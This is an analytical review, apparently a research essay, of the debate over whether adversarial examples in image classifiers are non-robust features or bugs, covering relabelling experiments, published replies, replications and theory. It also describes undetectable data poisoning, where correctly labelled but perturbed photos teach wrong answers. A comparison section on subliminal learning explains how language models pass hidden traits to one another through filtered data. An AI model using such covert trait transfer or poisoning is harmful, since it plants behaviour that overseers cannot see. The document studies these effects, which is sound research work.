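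Ilyas and colleagues also checked that they had not accidentally tuned their training settings to the CIFAR-10 test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer and slightly different test set collected by other researchers, the classifiers scored 55% after training on D_rand and 44% after training on D_det. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeats the random-label experiment and reports 74.5% accuracy on unaltered test photos.

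### Why the fixed rule makes a stronger test

A classifier trained on D_rand could in principle do well without using any non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a single robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attacker can shift by at most 0.1.

Suppose the feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and we label half of the cats and half of the dogs "cat" and the rest "dog". Before the perturbation, the feature averages zero under both labels, so it is useless for predicting them. The perturbation then raises it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog", so the averages become 0.1 and −0.1. A classifier could learn from this weak correlation that high values mean "cat". That rule works perfectly on ordinary photos, although the feature is robust and a person could see it.

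If a fixed rule swaps the two labels, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the perturbation raises the feature's value only from −1 to −0.9. Every picture labelled "dog" shows a cat and has a value of 0.9. A classifier that relied on this feature would learn that high values mean "dog" and would misclassify every ordinary photo.

The same reasoning applies to the real D_det. In the Restricted ImageNet version, training pictures that looked like cats had the label "frog", so the visible features of an ordinary cat photo from the test set are evidence for "frog". If the classifier answers "cat", it can only have learned to do so from the patterns that PGD added to pictures of dogs. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence than the 63.3% for D_rand, even though it is lower, because the visible features pointed to the wrong class on every photo.

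The researchers also built both datasets with a robust model instead of a standard one. Small perturbations rarely change a robust model's answer, so they should add little that predicts the new label. Classifiers trained on these versions finished with only 25.2% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set for D_rand and 5.8% for D_det. Accuracy had been higher earlier in training, but Ilyas and colleagues did not choose the best stopping point because they would have needed correctly labelled photos to find it.

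### Which pattern the new classifier prefers

A classifier can predict the training labels in D_det in two ways. It can learn which class the added patterns usually go with, or it can learn the shifted rule, under which a picture that looks like a dog, for example, is labeled "cat". Both work on the training pictures but give different answers on ordinary photos. The researchers could therefore tell which one the classifier had learned by scoring its answers on those photos against both the correct labels and the labels shifted by one class.

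| Model used to build D_det | Agreement with correct labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from a standard model, the new classifier's predictions matched the non-robust features far more often than the visible ones. When they came from a robust model, the classifier mostly learned the shifted rule. The visible features in such pictures can therefore be learned, but the classifier in the first row relied mostly on features that people can hardly see.

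This is direct evidence that standard training has no built-in preference for the features people use, as the form of the standard loss suggests. But it doesn't measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on non-robust features. The 100 steps of PGD strengthened the evidence for the target class, so the patterns in D_det may well be stronger than those in natural photos. Also, about 40% of the answers in the first row matched neither set of labels and remain unexplained.

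### From the new classifier back to the original one

The test scores come from the new classifier, but the claim that standard models rely on non-robust features also covers the classifier that PGD attacked. Engstrom and colleagues connect the two with an argument similar to their answer to Goh about mixed features.

The new classifier did not fail on ordinary test photos, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict labels in those photos. If PGD had exploited only patterns that matched the labels in the original training sample by accident, the new classifier would have learned to depend on those patterns and failed on the test photos.

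PGD also had no access to those test photos. It only followed the gradient of the original classifier's loss, so it changed pixels in directions that affect that classifier's output. The simplest explanation for the predictive patterns in the perturbations is that the original classifier treats them as evidence for the class they usually accompany. I find this a convincing argument that standard networks use such patterns, but the experiments do not measure how much of the original 95.3% accuracy comes from them.

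These results also don't imply that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues say so in a footnote, and Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. A relabelled dataset can teach a new classifier something useful even if many of its perturbations, or parts of each one, exploit quirks of the original network. But the results do show that removing such quirks would not be enough to make classifiers robust, because a network without them could still use fragile patterns that predict the label.

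The amount of useful signal also varies with the type of perturbation. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* compares ordinary perturbations, which PGD computes separately for each photo, with universal ones, which use a single pattern that has to work on many photos. Training on relabelled photos with universal perturbations gave only 23.2% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for ordinary ones.

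A high score also does not prove that the patterns are meaningless to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes, as a partial explanation of the relabelling result, that the perturbations contain features of the target class that people can recognise. If so, the new classifiers learned at least partly from faint versions of familiar features. They would still have learned from what the perturbation added, but Ilyas and colleagues' description of non-robust features as "incomprehensible to humans" would be too strong.

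### An explanation of transfer

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If a fragile pattern predicts "cat" in the data, two networks trained on separate samples of that data are both likely to learn it. A perturbation that adds the pattern to a dog photo will then push both towards "cat". This would explain Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that different models often make the same mistake on an altered digit.

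Ilyas and colleagues also predicted that some architectures would be better than others at learning the particular non-robust features a ResNet-50 uses. Those architectures should score higher after training on a D_det dataset made with a ResNet-50, and standard models with those architectures should be easier to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. They measured both quantities for five architectures and found that the two rose together. The pattern also held when they counted an attack as successful only if the model it was transferred to predicted the exact class the attacker wanted.

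The trend is based on only five architectures, which differ in many ways that could affect both quantities. Nakkiran added another case by constructing perturbations designed not to transfer. A classifier trained on images with these perturbations did not learn to classify ordinary photos, and Engstrom and colleagues report that this result lies close to the trend line for the five architectures.

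Later work suggests that the shared features include less fragile ones. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, adversarial examples made for a robust model fool standard models more often than examples made for another standard model, although the advantage shrinks if the robust model was trained against perturbations that were too large. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) likewise finds that slightly robust networks, trained against very small perturbations, share features with every standard network tested, while no standard network overlapped substantially with all the others.

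This result is compatible with the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues because robustness depends on how large a perturbation is allowed. A feature can withstand the tiny perturbations used to train a slightly robust network but fail under the larger ones used in an attack. Training against tiny perturbations may remove the patterns specific to one network and leave those that many networks learn. The result does mean, however, that a standard network's non-robust features include many that other networks don't share.

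The networks in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments all learned from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues also studied networks trained in other ways, such as contrastive learning, where a network learns to recognise altered copies of the same picture without using labels. They found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained in these different ways, even when the pictures come from the same dataset.

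## Do the published replies overturn the finding?

In August 2019, three months after Ilyas and colleagues released their paper, Distill published six comments on it with the authors' answers. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) describe the exchange in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Two initially sceptical commenters, Goh and Nakkiran, independently reimplemented the relabelling experiments. Goh reproduced the results for both D_rand, where each photo is perturbed towards a random class, and D_det, where it is perturbed towards the next class on the list. Nakkiran reproduced D_det under two kinds of budget and found that the effect persisted under many changes to the training settings. None of the commenters' replications failed, so the dispute is about what the results mean.

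### Robust features in the perturbations

The weakness of D_rand is that its perturbations can push robust features slightly towards the new labels. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated how much of the accuracy could come from this.

Goh started with a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10 and used as features the ten weighted sums of pixels it computes, one per class. Because these features are linear, he could calculate exactly how far an attack can move them, without relying on PGD to find the worst case. He required each feature to keep the sign of its average correlation with at least one class under any perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.25. He also required that, for at least 80% of the test photos, no such perturbation could change the classifier's answer.

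Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled pictures, using only these ten numbers for each picture. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test photos, where guessing would score 10%, it scored 23.5% after training on D_rand and 6.81% after training on D_det.

Goh describes the first figure as 23.5% "out of 88%" and the second as 6.81% out of 44%. The 44% matches the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues report for D_det on CIFAR-10, but their CIFAR-10 result for D_rand is 63.3%, not 88%. The 88% appears to be the 87.9% they report for D_rand on Restricted ImageNet. Their control dataset of rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures, a different experiment, gave 87.68%, which also rounds to 88%. Measured against 63.3%, robust features alone reach 37% of the full score instead of 27%, so Goh's error made the leakage look smaller than it was.

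Neither percentage is strictly a share of the original accuracy, because Goh's test shows what a classifier could learn from these ten features, and the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained may have used others to classify the same photos. Goh points out that the figure is also a lower bound, since a deep network might extract more from robust features than ten weighted sums do. In the original paper, when Ilyas and colleagues built D_rand by attacking a robust model, whose features should be mostly robust, the new classifier scored 25.2%. This suggests that the true amount may not be much larger than Goh's figure.

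In D_det, robust features point to the wrong label, which explains why the score was below the 10% expected from guessing. Goh certified his features only up to a perturbation of 0.25, half the budget Ilyas and colleagues used, so a perturbation of 0.5 might still reverse some of them. But if the perturbations in D_det had reversed them, the score should have been above 10%.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that this concern was one of their main reasons for building D_det. Goh agrees that D_det provides stronger evidence and considers it plausible that non-robust features account for most of its accuracy. His comment therefore weakens the evidence from D_rand, including the 87.9% accuracy, but not the evidence from D_det, which is the more important experiment.

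### Perturbations that teach almost nothing

Nakkiran asked whether every adversarial example contains useful patterns. He suspected that ordinary PGD adds them as a side effect. For example, planes usually appear against a blue sky, so following the gradient to make a network label a dog as a plane may also make the picture bluer. He therefore looked for perturbations that fool one network without adding patterns that other networks would use to identify the target class.

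Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of the ResNet-50) to attack, and ten more from different random starting points. His attack then minimised

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

where *f* is the network under attack, the *f_i* are the ten others and *y* is the correct label. The first term rewards changes that make *f* answer "plane". The second penalises changes that make the other networks stop answering "dog".

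With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack fooled its target on 98.6% of photos, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But only 0.8% of its examples made a freshly trained ResNet-18 give the same wrong answer, compared with 52.1% for PGD. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the transfer rate was 1.7%, compared with 82.5% for PGD. The ResNet-18 was not one of the ten networks in the formula, so the perturbations avoided patterns that networks of this kind generally learn.

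Nakkiran then used both kinds of perturbation to build versions of D_det. The table compares them with the original experiment. "Correct" is the new classifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos. "Shifted" is how often it gave the next class on the list, which is the answer it would give if it had learned from the visible content of its training pictures.

| Experiment | Perturbation | Budget | Correct | Shifted |
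|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Ordinary PGD | L2, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran | Ordinary PGD | L2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | Ordinary PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran | Non-transferring | L2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran | Non-transferring | L-infinity, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last two rows show that adversarial examples can be bugs in the sense used in this debate. The perturbations reliably fooled one network, but a new network trained on the perturbed photos learned almost nothing about the true classes. Since the attack succeeded on nearly every photo, most photos have a perturbation of this kind within the same budget as an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

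The third row poses a different problem for the original authors. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD added only a small amount of non-robust signal, the new classifier would still mostly follow the visible features, and they cite the first row as evidence that it does not. But in Nakkiran's L-infinity experiment, the classifier did mostly follow the visible features, by 40.4% to 23.7%. His budgets were also larger, so one might expect his perturbations to add more useful signal. An L2 budget of 2.5 is five times the original one, and a change of 8/255 to every colour value has an L2 norm of about 1.7.

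The two experiments also differ in network, type of budget and number of PGD steps (100 in the original and 10 in Nakkiran's), and neither comment separates the effects of these differences. The first row therefore does not support a general rule that standard training favours non-robust features when both kinds are available. The 23.7% score still supports the existence of non-robust features, because a classifier that learned only the visible features of its training pictures would score about 2.5% on the correct labels, as the last row shows.

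Crawford and colleagues later repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50s. Ordinary perturbations gave 62.0% for D_rand and 33.4% for D_det, while Nakkiran's non-transferring kind gave 11.3% and 7.8%. The researchers also made harmless edits to both kinds of adversarial example, such as flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the picture. After these edits, the attacked network still gave the attacker's chosen answer for 95.1% of the ordinary examples but for only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones. It went back to the original class for 85.7% of the non-transferring examples.

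Nakkiran sums up his result as "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". Whether the first half holds seems to depend on the budget. Crawford and colleagues applied their test with four copies of the network to successful PGD examples. On their scale, 1 is the typical difference between ordinary photos of the two classes. The table gives the share of examples that scored below 0.1, meaning that they mostly exploited quirks of the one network.

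| L-infinity budget | Share of successful examples below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Very small attacks on a standard network thus mostly exploit bugs, and larger ones mostly exploit patterns that other networks have learned too. An attacker needed an average L2 perturbation of 0.38 to change these shared patterns sufficiently. The original budget of 0.5 is only a little larger, so D_det probably contained both kinds of attack.

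Nakkiran also considered what would happen if someone perturbed every training photo towards the next class but kept the correct labels. This is D_det with the labels renamed, so a classifier trained on these photos should often name the previous class on the list, for instance by calling cats birds. From the original 43.7%, Nakkiran infers that it would do so on about the same share of ordinary photos. Someone who inspected the training set would find nothing wrong, since every picture would look normal and have the right label.

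### Black and white squares

The non-transferring perturbations still came from photos, which may contain non-robust features that contribute in some less obvious way. Nakkiran therefore also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. Each picture is a CIFAR-sized square that is almost entirely black or white:

$$x=\eta\,(y\cdot\mathbf{1}+u)$$

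Here *y* is the label, +1 for white and −1 for black, and **1** is a picture whose values are all 1. The noise *u* shifts each value by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. The factor η is normally 1, but in 10% of the pictures it is −1. A factor of −1 turns a white square black without changing its label, so these pictures are mislabeled.

A simple classifier that averages the pixels solves this problem robustly. Every value is at least 0.9 away from zero, so an attacker who may change each value by less than 0.9 cannot turn a light pixel dark, and the classifier will always report the colour correctly. It will agree with only 90% of the labels, but no classifier can do better on new pictures.

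Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such squares until it gave the listed label for 99.9% of them, so it must have memorised nearly all of the roughly 1,000 wrong labels. A white square with the label "black" differs from other white squares only in its pixel noise, so the network's output has to change steeply over tiny differences in the picture. Changing each pixel value by 0.01, a tenth of the maximum noise, flipped the trained network's answer for almost all test pictures. The network was still robust after one pass through the training set, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

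Both kinds of noise are necessary. Without wrong labels the network would have nothing to memorise, and without pixel noise it could not tell the wrongly labelled squares from the correctly labelled ones, because they would be identical.

Engstrom and colleagues welcome the example as a demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial vulnerability, which earlier theoretical work had suggested. They say it also shows the influence of the data, because networks trained on squares without label noise do not become vulnerable.

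It is unclear how much of the fragility of ordinary image classifiers has this cause. Nakkiran's network had to memorise wrong labels for a tenth of its training pictures. CIFAR-10's test set cannot contain nearly so large a share of wrong labels, because the best standard model in Bunzel's comparison agrees with 99.5% of the test labels. Other forms of overfitting may matter, but the squares do not show how often they occur.

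### Learning from wrong labels

In D_rand and D_det, every picture has a label that a trained network would give it. Wallace (2019) argues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a new classifier can learn because of this agreement, and that the perturbations are unnecessary. He calls the process a form of distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network.

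To show this, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, after which it classified 63.1% of test photos correctly. He had it label all 50,000 training photos and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. He then trained a new ResNet-18 on these photos, using the first model's incorrect labels and leaving the images unchanged. The new model classified 49.7% of ordinary test photos correctly.

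In another experiment, Wallace trained a small network to read MNIST digits with 99.1% accuracy, then had it label Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures of the same size. The network could only answer with a digit, so it might label a dress "8". A new network trained only on these labeled clothing pictures read 91.04% of real digits correctly. This rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match MNIST.

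He also gave a small example with no general pattern in the data to learn. He placed 32 points at random in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a network to classify all 32 correctly. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first and their wrong labels, classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly. It had recovered part of the first network's boundary between the classes.

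This last example would be a serious problem if it matched the original experiment, but Wallace tested the second network on the points that the first had memorised, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on photos that neither network had seen in training. Copying a boundary that reflects only memorised accidents of the training data would not help the second network classify new photos.

Engstrom and colleagues make essentially this argument in their reply. They also distinguish copying a network's parameters from learning to use the same features. Copying parameters cannot explain their results, because new classifiers with different architectures also learned from the relabelled pictures. They accept that the new classifiers learned to use the same features, which they call "feature distillation", and say that this is exactly their hypothesis.

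They explain Wallace's mislabelled photos in the same way. A half-trained network may learn that green backgrounds usually go with frogs, and so label a horse on grass "frog". A student trained on this wrong label still correctly learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it on real frog photos.

Wallace's summary suggests that a student trained on any large enough set of pictures labelled by a network will learn to classify as the network does. This is roughly true for a linear classifier, because a limited number of consistently labelled points determines its boundary. Neural networks can fit the same labelled points in many ways. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples also show that labels that agree with the teacher's are not enough. The teacher gave nearly all of those pictures the labels they had in the student's training set, yet the student learned almost nothing about the true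 classes from them.

The reply convincingly defends the claim that the transmitted features are useful, but Wallace's experiments limit what a high test score can prove. A student can learn from wrong labels to recognise a green background, which people can see and a small perturbation cannot reverse. The test score therefore shows only that the student learned something predictive. The evidence that the learned features are also fragile comes from how D_det was built, with perturbations of L2 norm at most 0.5 adding those features to pictures of another class.

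The reply mentions a further difficulty with the clothing experiment but does not treat it separately. The pictures contain no digits, so what the student learned about digits came from the teacher's labels, from shapes that clothes and digits share, and from how such networks tend to generalise. A relabelled dataset can therefore teach patterns that its pictures do not contain in any obvious form.

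### A comparison with subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a related effect in language models, which they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to owls and train a student model on the rest. The student then also tends to name the owl as its favourite animal.

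In subliminal learning, as with D_det, a network learns something from its training data that a person cannot see there. If the cause were the same, one would expect the hidden signal to work for other networks too, as adversarial patterns do to a considerable extent. Ilyas and colleagues trained their new classifiers from scratch and also got the result with other architectures. But Blank and colleagues report that subliminal learning succeeds primarily when teacher and student start from the same model.

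The difference is especially clear in a version with MNIST digits, described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach (2026)*. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Researchers train the teacher to classify digits using only the first ten outputs, then train a student to reproduce the extra outputs on pictures of random noise. The student sees no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's answers about digits, yet it acquires some of the teacher's ability to read them. The student has to start with the same parameter values as the teacher. Wallace's student also learned digits from pictures without digits, but it started from new random values, and its training labels were the teacher's answers about digits.

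Blank and colleagues studied why the signal in language models is so specific. They approximated a teacher's preference by a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal values to shift its behaviour. If a model can recognise the hidden signal in some text, adding the corresponding vector should help it predict that text. Vectors from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, two language models from different developers, reliably helped each model predict its own output. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting number lists from Qwen. The test is indirect because it measures prediction without training one model on the other's numbers. Blank and colleagues conclude that some effects of a steering vector are related to its meaning and others are accidents of the particular model, and that only the accidental ones remain in the filtered number lists.

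*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation (2026)* supports this account with an experiment in which adding random noise to the parameters made subliminal learning more effective. This result would be surprising if the number lists contained faint but meaningful references to owls.

Traits can sometimes pass between different models. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite recent work in which this happened when the teacher answered a wide range of questions instead of only continuing number lists. The effect also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three open models when they adjusted all the parameters, but a clear effect when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA in its title.

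In its usual form, subliminal learning resembles Nakkiran's bugs more than it resembles the features in D_det, because it relies on connections specific to one network. The student and teacher share more than the features they have learned from the data, which is the explanation Engstrom and colleagues ruled out for their own results.

Research on subliminal learning also suggests some caution about negative results such as Nakkiran's, because a student model can fail to learn information that is present in its training data. Hu and colleagues searched for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce a given set of number lists. They could recover instructions that named the teacher's favourite animal even from data that had failed to change a student's preferences. In Nakkiran's case, however, the transfer test supports the negative result, since other trained networks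 did not respond to the perturbations either.

### Fine detail, fog and painting styles

In their comment, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks do not dispute the finding. Researchers who study classifiers under changing conditions already knew that classifiers rely on superficial correlations that hold in the training data and may fail elsewhere, and Gilmer and Hendrycks consider the finding a special case of this.

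Their main example involves spatial frequency. The low frequencies of a picture are its gradual changes in brightness and colour, and the high frequencies are its fine detail. When researchers removed all but the highest frequencies from ImageNet photos, the results looked uniformly grey to people. Models trained and tested on these pictures still picked the right class out of 1,000 for 50% of them.

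This experiment is useful because it avoids several of the other objections. It uses no adversarial perturbations, so robust features cannot leak in through them, and no teacher network supplies the labels. The predictive patterns were in the original photos. They are not entirely alien to people, though, because increasing the contrast of the grey pictures makes the hidden detail visible. The experiment also does not measure whether a perturbation within a given size limit could reverse the patterns, although this is plausible because they are faint.

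Gilmer and Hendrycks also warn against assuming that adversarial training makes classifiers robust in general. It makes them less sensitive to middle- and high-frequency changes but more sensitive to low-frequency ones. Fog is mostly a low-frequency change, and adversarial training reduced accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. A "robust" model is therefore robust only to the kind of change it was trained on, and since people have little trouble with moderate fog, the model's remaining features need not be the ones people use.

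Engstrom and colleagues agree that researchers should study many more kinds of change. They regard the high-frequency result as further evidence for their view, since it is another case of a model learning from patterns that people cannot see. They disagree about how familiar the idea was, saying that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would lose, not as a consequence of relying on useful features.

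Reiichiro Nakano's comment is about style transfer, which redraws a photo in the style of a painting by matching a network's internal values. It works well with an older network called VGG and poorly with standard ResNets. Nakano found that it works with an adversarially trained ResNet, which suggests that robust features are closer to what people notice in a picture. This puzzled Engstrom and colleagues at first, because VGG's answers are not much more robust than a standard ResNet's. When they measured individual layers, they found that VGG's early layers, which style transfer mainly uses, are almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. They present this as suggestive and leave the explanation open.

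### The narrower claim

The original paper's title says that adversarial examples "are not bugs", and many readers took this literally. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues reject that reading and accept that overfitting and high-dimensional geometry can also produce adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues now cite Nakkiran's construction in their paper.

Engstrom and colleagues also say they do not claim that adversarial examples result purely from the dataset. They argue that the dataset plays some part, and cite the robustified pictures as evidence. The AutoAttack results weaken this evidence, and so does a later replication by Crawford and colleagues. In the replication, training on the robustified pictures raised accuracy under attack from 3.7% to 42.2% at a budget of 3/255. At 8/255, accuracy reached only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

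The remaining claim is that adversarial vulnerability can arise from features that help classify ordinary photos, so fixing bugs will not remove it. None of the six comments contradicts this. Goh's test supports it for D_det, and Nakkiran's own replication with ordinary PGD also supports it.

Crawford and colleagues later ran something close to a direct test. They trained a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that keeps the loss low even when the parameters change slightly, and found that it removed many of the bugs. At a budget of 3/255, the share of successful attacks that mainly exploited quirks of that network fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average perturbation needed to change the patterns shared by several networks stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Under attack at 3/255, the network with fewer bugs classified 7.5% of photos correctly,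 compared with 3.7% for the standard one. At 8/255, both scored below 1%.

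## Do these features belong to the data or to the network?

Crawford and colleagues treat a pattern as a feature of the data if several separately trained copies of a network respond to it. But their copies had the same architecture, training method and training pictures, so the shared responses may come from the architecture or training method rather than the pictures.

A pattern's ability to predict the label is a property of the photos, and the pattern would be predictive even if nobody had ever trained a network on them. Whether a tiny change to the pattern flips a network's answer depends on the network too, because another network might ignore the pattern or give it little weight.

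### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features stay useful under different training methods. They used the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to make robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet). They then trained networks on each version in the ordinary way, with labels, and by three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, masked image modelling (the network fills in hidden parts of a picture) and diffusion (the network removes added noise).

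To score a network, the researchers froze it and trained a linear classifier on its internal values. They divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the same training method reached with the original photos. A ratio of 1 means the rebuilt pictures were as useful as the photos. They defined the usefulness of a set of features as its lowest ratio across the four methods.

On CIFAR-10, that worst ratio was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust features reached 0.645 in ordinary training but only 0.141 with diffusion, while the robust features reached 0.880 in ordinary training and 0.861 with diffusion. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than "real" features.

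Adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks trained with different methods, which supports part of this. Among networks trained with labels, they transferred well between three different architectures, so the training method has more effect than the architecture on which perturbations a network is sensitive to.

The patterns could still be in the data despite the low scores. In a picture rebuilt from a standard model, the predictive patterns are faint, and most of what the pixels contain has nothing to do with the label. A network that learns by filling gaps or removing noise lowers its loss mainly by modelling this unrelated content, and only labels single out the faint part. One would therefore expect a low ratio even if the faint part predicted the label perfectly. Photos do contain faint predictive detail, since networks can classify unaltered photos from their highest frequencies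 alone. Li and colleagues have shown that networks learn such detail when they are trained on labels it helps predict, and mostly don't otherwise.

### What a perturbation contains

A perturbation looks like noise, so it is puzzling that a new network can learn to recognise cats from it. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave a mathematical account for small networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They assumed that the training pictures are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two of them resemble each other much when one compares them pixel by pixel. After long training, such a network classifies a picture *z* by the sign of

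$$\sum_{n}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n, z\rangle$$

Here $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the training pictures and their labels, the λs are positive weights, and the angle brackets are the sum of the products of corresponding pixels, a measure of similarity. In effect, the network compares *z* with every training picture and adds up the weighted similarities, counting those for pictures labeled −1 as negative. The perturbation that raises this total fastest adds a little of every picture labeled +1 and subtracts a little of every picture labeled −1, so it is a faint blend of the whole training set.

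A purely linear classifier shows why a second classifier can learn from this. Suppose that the classifier is a weighted sum of the pixels, that its weights start at zero, and that training follows the gradient of the simple loss from the definitions for a time *T*. The weights end up at *Tu*, where *u* is the average of $y_n x_n$ over the training set. If the classes are equally common, *u* is half the difference between the average picture of one class and that of the other. The best perturbation of size ε towards a new label $t_n$ is $\epsilon\, t_n u/\|u\|$. Training a second classifier for a time *T′* on the perturbed pictures with their new labels gives it the weights

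$$w' = T'\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} t_n x_n \;+\; \epsilon\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right)$$

The first term comes from the wrongly labelled pictures and the second from the perturbations. With random new labels, the first term shrinks towards zero as the number of pictures *N* grows. The second term remains because each perturbation and its label have matching signs. The second classifier then makes the same predictions as the first, however small ε is.

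If every picture gets the opposite label, the first term becomes −*u*, and the second classifier agrees with the first only if ε is larger than the length of *u*. The feature the classifier uses counts as non-robust under the same condition, since its robust usefulness, before scaling, is the length of *u* minus ε. The linear case thus reproduces the difference between D_rand and D_det. Any feature can leak through random labels, but a fixed labeling rule works only for features that the perturbation can reverse.

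Kumano and colleagues' formula for their network has the same two terms, and their main theorem also covers random labels. For opposite labels, they add the assumption that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. They also analysed perturbations added to random noise instead of photos, which rules out any help from a photo's background. They found that classifiers trained on this perturbed noise could still classify natural data.

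A second paper drops the assumption that the pictures are nearly orthogonal. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks so wide that their parameters hardly move during training. For the simple loss, they proved that the perturbation of picture $x_n$ points in the direction of

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k} y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k \;+\; \xi_n$$

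The factor Φ is always positive and reflects how often a random hidden unit is active for both pictures, and $\xi_n$ is a remainder. The first part can grow in size in proportion to the training time and the square root of the number of pixel values, while the remainder stays roughly constant. A second network trained only on perturbations then agrees with the first on any input where two explicit formulas, one for each network, give values that have the same sign and are far enough from zero. The required width grows with the square of the number of pixel values, and this square is about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 picture, although around 100 hidden units were enough in experiments with artificial data.

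These theorems explain how apparent noise can carry information about a dataset. They are less informative about whether that information is useful, because they concern whether the second network imitates the first, not whether the first is accurate. A first network that had memorised accidental patterns would pass those on too, as in Wallace's example with 32 randomly labelled points. The first paper also leaves open whether the transmitted features are robust.

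*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the same result without any useful patterns in the perturbations. It models photos as lying on something like a thin sheet within the space of all possible pictures. In an example with cats and guacamole, training places the network's boundary just below the sheet at the cat photos and just above it at the guacamole photos. If the gap is one unit and an attack moves each photo two units straight off the sheet, the altered cats lie two units below it with the label "guacamole", and the altered guacamoles lie two units above it with the label "cat". A second network can separate them with a boundary that runs one unit below the sheet at the cats and one unit above it at the guacamoles. This matches the first network's boundary, so the second network classifies ordinary photos correctly.

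This works for the training photos. But a new photo will fall on the correct side of the second network's boundary only if something in the altered pictures generalises. It is also hard to see how the model would explain Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations, which pushed photos across the first network's boundary too but taught a new network almost nothing.

### More features than dimensions

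Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store features. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values, so that the layer's output *h* is a sum

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i f_i + b$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present in the current input, and *b* is a constant. A layer with *n* units has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other. Superposition is the representation of more than *n* features in such a layer, using directions that are only nearly at right angles. It works well if the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any given input.

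Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. When feature *i* is present, feature *j* also appears to be slightly present, by the amount $a_i\langle f_i,f_j\rangle$. Networks can learn thresholds that suppress small false signals, but an attacker can make the signals add up. For example, suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps with those of 100 unrelated features by 0.05 each, positively for some and negatively for others. If each of these features varies at random by 0.1, the false signals mostly cancel, typically totaling about 0.05, which a threshold of 0.1 removes. If an attacker chooses the sign of each change, the signals add up to 0.5.

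The arithmetic is the same as for the 10,000 weak pixels. But each weak pixel did predict the label, while the 100 overlaps may only reflect how this network packed its features. If so, an attack that uses the overlaps would add no evidence for "cat" to the photo.

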